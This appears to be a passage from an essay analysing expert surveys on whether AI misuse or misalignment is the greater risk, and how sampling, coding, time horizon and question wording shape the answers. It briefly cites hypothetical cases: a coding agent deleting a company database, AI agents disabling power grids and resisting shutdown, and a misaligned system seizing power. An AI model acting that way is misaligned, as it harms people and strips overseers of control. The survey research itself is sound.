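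The panel's second dispute was about harm that governments cause deliberately. Commenting on discrimination, one expert wrote that governments and organisations were "already actively choosing to use AI to discriminate at scale", and gave the treatment of the Uyghurs as an example. The expert acknowledged that another scheme might classify intentional discrimination differently. The results could therefore count an ethics researcher's fear of state misuse as "discrimination", and a reader looking for misuse would miss it.

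Another participant was most concerned about unequal performance, loss of shared reality and fraud, because these dangers were already growing and did not "depend on speculative breakthroughs". This list combines a classic subject of AI ethics, unequal performance, with a form of criminal misuse, fraud.

### More agreement about who should act

The experts agreed more readily about who is responsible for the risks than about how dangerous they are. They rated seven kinds of organisation or person on a five-point scale, from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3.

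In London, two-thirds of researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since technologists have often found it easy to blame users instead. Both surveys suggest that many technical people support a position AI ethics researchers have long argued for.

Some panel members did resist it. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would make only blunt knives, while determined criminals would switch to clubs. Another expert took the opposite view and compared AI developers to social media companies. Individuals are responsible for the false stories they share, this expert argued, but the companies are better placed to stop the stories from spreading.

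These two experts disagree about whether misuse is mainly the user's fault or a failure of the company that supplied the tool, but they could agree completely about how likely it is. A survey limited to which risk is greatest would record no difference between them, although one would presumably support much stricter rules for developers.

### Surveys that ask about AI as a whole

Earlier surveys reached more people or had better-known results, but many were not designed to compare misuse with misalignment. Saeri and colleagues observe that previous work mostly assessed AI's overall risk, and that few studies had systematically compared risks such as misuse and malfunction.

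The best-known example is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expected terrorists to use AI to start a pandemic could have given the same answer as one who expected a misaligned system to seize power. The survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, which comes closer to comparing misuse with misalignment. But its respondents were AI researchers in general, so it cannot show how alignment researchers differ from officials.

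O'Donovan and colleagues object to the question about extinction for another reason. They think it treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and leaves no room for those who would describe the risks in other terms. This is a fair objection to using the result as a general measure of what researchers worry about. It is weaker if the aim is to find out how likely researchers think extinction is, because an open question about their worries would not reveal that.

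Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. According to Saeri and colleagues, research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. That may be another division among experts, but it concerns the size of the danger from AI, not whether misuse or misalignment would be the cause.

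O’Donovan and colleagues also describe three surveys with other aims:

- Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.
- Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public.
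- The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 1,013 AI experts and found that, like the public, they wanted more regulation.

Each result bears on only part of the question. Someone with doubts about AGI has reason to worry less about misaligned AGI, but may or may not fear criminals who use AI. Support for regulation is even harder to interpret, because a supporter could want rules against fraud, discrimination or uncontrolled agents.

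### Which communities the surveys reach

The Delphi panel was too small and too mixed to show differences between professions, though it is the most promising source for them. Of the 227 members counted by type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues report the answers only in aggregate.

Separate figures for the 12 people in government would have been weak evidence of what officials in general think. If three of them had chosen misalignment as a top concern, the share would be 25 per cent, but even if the 12 had been a random sample of officials, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5 and 57 per cent. They were not a random sample, because they had to have worked on AI risk or published about it, which excludes most legislators and civil servants.

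Sorting the panel by subject would also be difficult, because its members claimed expertise in an average of more than eight of the 24 risks. Of these members, 155 claimed expertise in governance failures, 125 in misalignment and 100 in unfair discrimination, and many must have claimed more than one of these. Many of the paper's authors also served on the panel, and their employers include RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The study's data are public, so other researchers may be able to compare members who claimed expertise in misalignment but not discrimination with those who claimed the reverse. That would come closer to comparing safety and ethics researchers than any figure in the paper does.

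The table shows how much coverage each group gets in the main surveys, including the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues and the one from the 2026 summit.

| Group | Closest survey | Misuse and misalignment in the same survey? | Separate results for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in general | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, if respondents raised them | Yes |
| AI safety and governance researchers | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes |
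| Leaders in existential security | Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Yes, as priorities for future effort | Yes |
| Officials and legislators | Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No; 12 panel members worked in government |
| AI ethics researchers | Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No; 100 panel members claimed expertise in discrimination |
| National security officials | None of these surveys identifies them | No | No |

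## Why agreement is hard to measure

Anyone comparing officials with alignment researchers has to decide who counts as an official, which answers count as misuse, how far ahead respondents should look and how to word the questions. Each of these choices can change which danger ranks first, even if nobody's beliefs change. Sending the existing questionnaires to more officials, security analysts and ethics researchers would therefore not be enough to show whether the communities agree.

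### Who belongs to a community

Neither the policy community nor the alignment research community has a membership list, so readers could dispute whether McLean's interviewees represented alignment researchers. McLean chose his 17 experts for their seniority and their varied opinions and backgrounds, but also because he could easily track them down. In the forum discussion *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, one reader objected that most of them worked for leading AI companies, for Open Philanthropy or for its close allies and grantees, and thought such people were generally more optimistic than those at organisations such as MIRI.

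One reply pointed out that McLean had never claimed to have a representative sample. Another questioned whether the phrase meant anything here. It could mean that everyone who has done any work on AI safety has the same chance of selection, that influential people count for more, or that whoever chooses the sample gives more weight to experts whose views they respect.

The same problem arises with officials. Suppose 1,000 people in a government work on AI rules and ten of them make the decisions. A survey that counts everyone equally would give almost the same result whatever the ten believed. It would be useful for studying the civil service but not for predicting what the government will do.

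Even with a good list, only some people reply. The London survey's response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started it, but O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at AI Impacts, uses roughly the lower figure in its *FAQ* when she compares the London survey with her own, which had a response rate of 15 per cent in 2023.

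A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought this likely, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 per cent. Paul Christiano replied that about 40 per cent of respondents had put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more, and that the true share would be about 20 per cent if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as the others. He found such a large effect implausible, because response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of only about 1.5 at most.

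The same reasoning gives some support to the London result, which ranked malicious use above alignment. Differences in response rates could explain that order only if people worried about malicious use were more than two and a half times as likely to reply as people worried about alignment.

No such calculation can account for people who were never invited. AI Impacts recruited authors from six leading publication venues, but not from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes this objection from Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Mitchell was invited but ignored the email, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do extra work.

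Self-selection affects other kinds of survey too. Saeri and colleagues let experts volunteer through a public form, and acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from AI Impacts to the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, but the organisers had also added a few words to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years later.

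### Which answers count as misuse

The London survey has about 50 labels for its written answers, and a reader has to combine several of them to compare misuse with misalignment. The table shows three ways to combine them.

| Labels counted as misuse | Labels counted as misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use; misuse | Alignment and control; existential risk | 20.5% | 7.4% |
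| Malicious use | Alignment and control; existential risk | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Malicious use | Alignment and control; existential risk; advanced AI; disempowerment; safety | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Misuse leads by almost three to one in the first row and misalignment is slightly ahead in the last, although both rows are based on the same written answers.

These totals are approximate, because an answer with several labels counts more than once. The overlap among the misuse labels appears small. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 per cent, and O’Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers had at least one of the four. They give no such figure for the other side, where the overlap could easily be larger. An answer about a rogue AI killing everyone, for example, might well have received the labels for both alignment and existential risk.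 The true share in the last row could therefore be well below 12.0 per cent, in which case misuse would again have the larger share.

The last row is also the hardest to defend. The sample answer for "advanced AI" only calls AGI "the most interesting one". "Disempowerment" means losing agency or meaning through automation, which a perfectly obedient system could cause. Leaving out "misuse" makes sense, though, because that label could include honest mistakes. The middle row is the most reasonable of the three, and its gap is only about three percentage points.

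Some doubt would remain even after a more careful reading of the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement had shaped the categories. She also found that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it was often unclear whom they had in mind or whether they meant deliberate harm.

Giving respondents a fixed set of categories doesn't make their answers comparable if they interpret the categories differently. One member of the Delphi panel used the study's mixed category, "dangerous capabilities", for casualties from AI-assisted drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Someone who counted the whole category as misalignment would include those casualties, even though armies cause them on purpose.

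The study's misalignment category was just as broad. One expert's example was a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task, costing the company perhaps thousands of dollars. Another expert chose the category for "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", meaning the danger that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity. Saeri and colleagues could have recorded the same level of concern for both experts.

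A category's name can be misleading too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a group of survey questions headed "Loss of Human Control", including questions about whether AI will, in 10 to 20 years, manage medical treatment as well as doctors do, and whether people would prefer an AI teacher to a human one. An alignment researcher would call this automation, since a hospital could switch to AI doctors and still be able to turn them off.

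### Over what period

People who agree about every fact can still rank the dangers differently if they are thinking about different periods. Suppose two people both believe that misuse has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. They also believe that misaligned AI will not be capable enough to cause one in the next ten years, but will have a 3 per cent chance of doing so each year after that.

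The chance of at least one catastrophe over a period is 1 minus the chance of getting through every year without one. For misuse over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. For misalignment over fifty years, only the last forty count, so the chance is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or 70.4 per cent.

| Period | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0% |
| 15 years | 14.0% | 14.1% |
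| 50 years | 39.5% | 70.4% |

An official drawing up a five-year plan would put misuse first, while a researcher thinking about the next half-century would put misalignment first. If each told a journalist which risk was greater without giving a time frame, they would appear to disagree completely.

Surveys cover very different periods. The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, which Saeri and colleagues thought was near enough for experts to follow existing trends but far enough for AI to change substantially. They thought 10 or 15 years would have added much more uncertainty. AI Impacts gave some respondents a limit of a hundred years and others no limit. The London question about people's greatest worry specified no period, so one person may have thought about next year's elections and another about the next century.

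Differences in time horizon probably explain only part of the disagreement. The Delphi panel's five-year estimate for a catastrophe from misaligned AI was well above zero, so at least some of its members did not expect the next ten years to be safe. A survey could separate differences in time horizon from differences in expected risk by asking each person about several periods. If officials and alignment researchers gave similar answers for each period, their disagreement would come from planning for different periods rather than from expecting different risks.

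### How the question is worded

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, giving each respondent one version at random (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The general version set no time limit, the second set a limit of a hundred years, and the third was about human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the first two and 10 per cent for the third.

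This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction through loss of control at 10 per cent should put the chance of extinction from AI in general at 10 per cent or more. The respondents were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. The wording may have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more plausible. People also tend to choose round numbers, so a small change in opinion could have moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

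Changes in wording also make it hard to follow opinion over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the figure for human extinction was 2 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team behind the 2019 survey had reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. A higher figure in 2023 therefore may not mean that researchers had become more worried.

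Critics have objected to the framing of survey questions as well as their wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, objecting that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

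Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she disputes that the result arose because worried researchers were overrepresented. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have left in protest. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

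Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. A campaign by people who worry about AI risk could hardly have produced that result.

But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, some may write 5 per cent when they mean "unlikely, but I don't know". Christiano saw respondents' lack of thought about the subject as a much bigger complication than the low response rate. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses but argues that they are still informative, because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk.

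Grace's reply deals well with the charge of sample bias but less well with van Erven's objection, which matters more for comparing misuse with misalignment. The version of the question about control comes closer to naming a cause than the general version does, but there was no equivalent version about terrorists or dictators to compare it with.

### Likely, worrying or neglected

Even when scenarios are carefully worded, a person whose views haven't changed can rank them differently depending on the question. Imagine an analyst who thinks that AI-assisted fraud is almost certain to grow, that a misaligned system probably won't seize power but that this would be by far the worst outcome, and that hardly anyone is working to prevent a coup by people who control AI. She would name fraud as the most likely danger, misalignment as the most worrying, and coups as the one a new research institute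 should work on.

Experts on the Delphi panel used different criteria to answer the same question. Saeri and colleagues asked which risks most concerned them "about causing harm", not which ones needed more attention. One member left out some highly probable risks, such as privacy breaches, because governments and companies would probably deal with them, and instead chose risks that would be hard to prevent or reverse. Another picked the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years.

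When an alignment researcher says that misalignment is "the main risk" and an official says the same of misuse, they may not be contradicting each other. The researcher may mean the worst outcome, or the problem that would benefit most from one more person working on it. The official may mean the problem that is already harming people. People who report such statements as a disagreement need to know what each speaker meant.

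### Choosing words for an audience

People may also talk about the danger their audience is most likely to accept, rather than the one that worries them most. A researcher briefing a defence committee may discuss terrorists because its members already know how to think about them. A minister may avoid talk of AI takeover for fear of headlines about killer robots.

Some public statements vary with the audience. For example, Peter Kyle's letter to a committee chair about Britain's AI Security Institute mentioned risks from the models themselves, but the press release did not. The difference could reflect caution in front of the press, or it could equally reflect the room for more detail in a letter to a specialist.

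The AI safety community has discussed the problem more openly. When McLean asked interviewees what mistakes the community had made, a common theme was that it had put people off by pushing "weird or extreme views". Someone who believes this has a reason to talk about misalignment less, or in milder terms. The interviews don't show how many people have done so, or whether their views also changed.

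People may also cite survey results they doubt because the results help persuade readers. In the discussion of the AI Impacts survey, the commenter who doubted its response rate admitted having cited such results and could see that they served "a useful rhetorical function" because readers rarely check references, but did not think people should make a habit of it. Christiano replied that it was dishonest to cite work that you think provides no evidence. The exchange is a reason to check how a report uses a figure before assuming that its author believes the figure, though one person's remark cannot show that the practice is common.

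Audience effects need not favour misuse. Critics in AI ethics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Companies can benefit from talking about misuse too. Karanam argued in her article for Responsible AI UK that the word "misuse" can be "performative" when nobody specifies the kind of misuse or who is responsible. A company can promise to prevent misuse without saying whether that covers what its largest customers do.

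Researchers could test whether legislators respond more to warnings about misuse than to warnings about misalignment. They would randomly assign half of a group of legislators to read a briefing that justifies a rule on model security by the danger of terrorists. The other half would read a briefing that justifies the same rule by the danger of misaligned AI. If the first briefing won more support, advocates would have a clear motive to talk about misuse. The researchers would still have to interview speechwriters and lobbyists to find out whether they had acted on that motive.

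A different method can reveal opinions that people are reluctant to admit. Researchers could show half of a sample of officials four concerns about AI and ask only how many they share. The other half would see the same four plus AI takeover. If the first half averaged 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of officials would share that fifth concern, although no individual would have had to say so. The method needs a large sample because a small difference between two averages could easily arise by chance.

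### A study that could answer the question

A better survey would describe events instead of using labels such as "misuse" and "loss of control". Everyone would read the same short scenarios, for example:

- Terrorists use an AI system to design and release a pathogen, killing a million people.
- AI agents disable power grids and resist shutdown, although nobody told them to do either, and a million people die.
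- A head of government uses obedient AI systems to cancel elections and stay in power.
- A welfare agency's AI system wrongly stops payments to hundreds of thousands of people, and officials ignore their complaints.

The first two have the same death toll, so a difference in the answers would reflect the cause of the deaths. The third would show whether concern about misuse extends to governments. The fourth covers a harm that AI ethics researchers study but many lists of catastrophic risks leave out.

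Respondents would estimate how likely each of the four scenarios was within 5, 20 and 50 years. On a separate page, they would say how bad each would be, how much work was already being done to prevent it, and how they would divide 100 extra research grants among the four. Keeping these questions apart would let the researchers see whether two people disagreed about the future or only about what to do next. The researchers would randomize the order of the scenarios, in case people gave more weight to whichever came first.

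Each community would need its own sample. For AI ethics, people who publish at the FAccT and AIES conferences would be a reasonable starting point. For alignment, researchers could combine people who publish safety papers with the staff of safety organisations. For policy, they could use the staff lists of ministries and legislative committees that work on AI, and report results for decision-makers and advisers separately. Respondents would say whether they belonged to two communities, and the researchers would check whether moving those who did from one group to the other changed the results.

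Security officials would be the hardest to reach. Many of their names are secret, so their agencies would probably have to distribute the survey. The agencies could then decide who saw it, and some staff might doubt that their answers were anonymous. The results would still be more informative than speeches by the heads of the agencies, but less reliable than the results for the other groups.

With 200 replies from each community, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for a result near 50 per cent, and about 10 points for the difference between two communities. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15 per cent, getting 200 replies would take more than 1,300 invitations to each group, and a smaller country may not have that many officials working on AI. In that case, the researchers could invite fewer people and try to get a larger share of them to reply. They could also telephone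 some of those who did not reply and ask them a single question to see whether their views were different.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as agreement, because comparing averages can make profession seem to matter more than it does. Suppose that 65 per cent of alignment researchers and 50 per cent of officials thought the second scenario more likely than the first. A newspaper could truthfully report that most alignment researchers put misalignment first while officials were evenly split. But two alignment researchers picked at random would disagree about 46 per cent of the time, and a randomly picked alignment researcher and official would disagree 50 per cent of the time.
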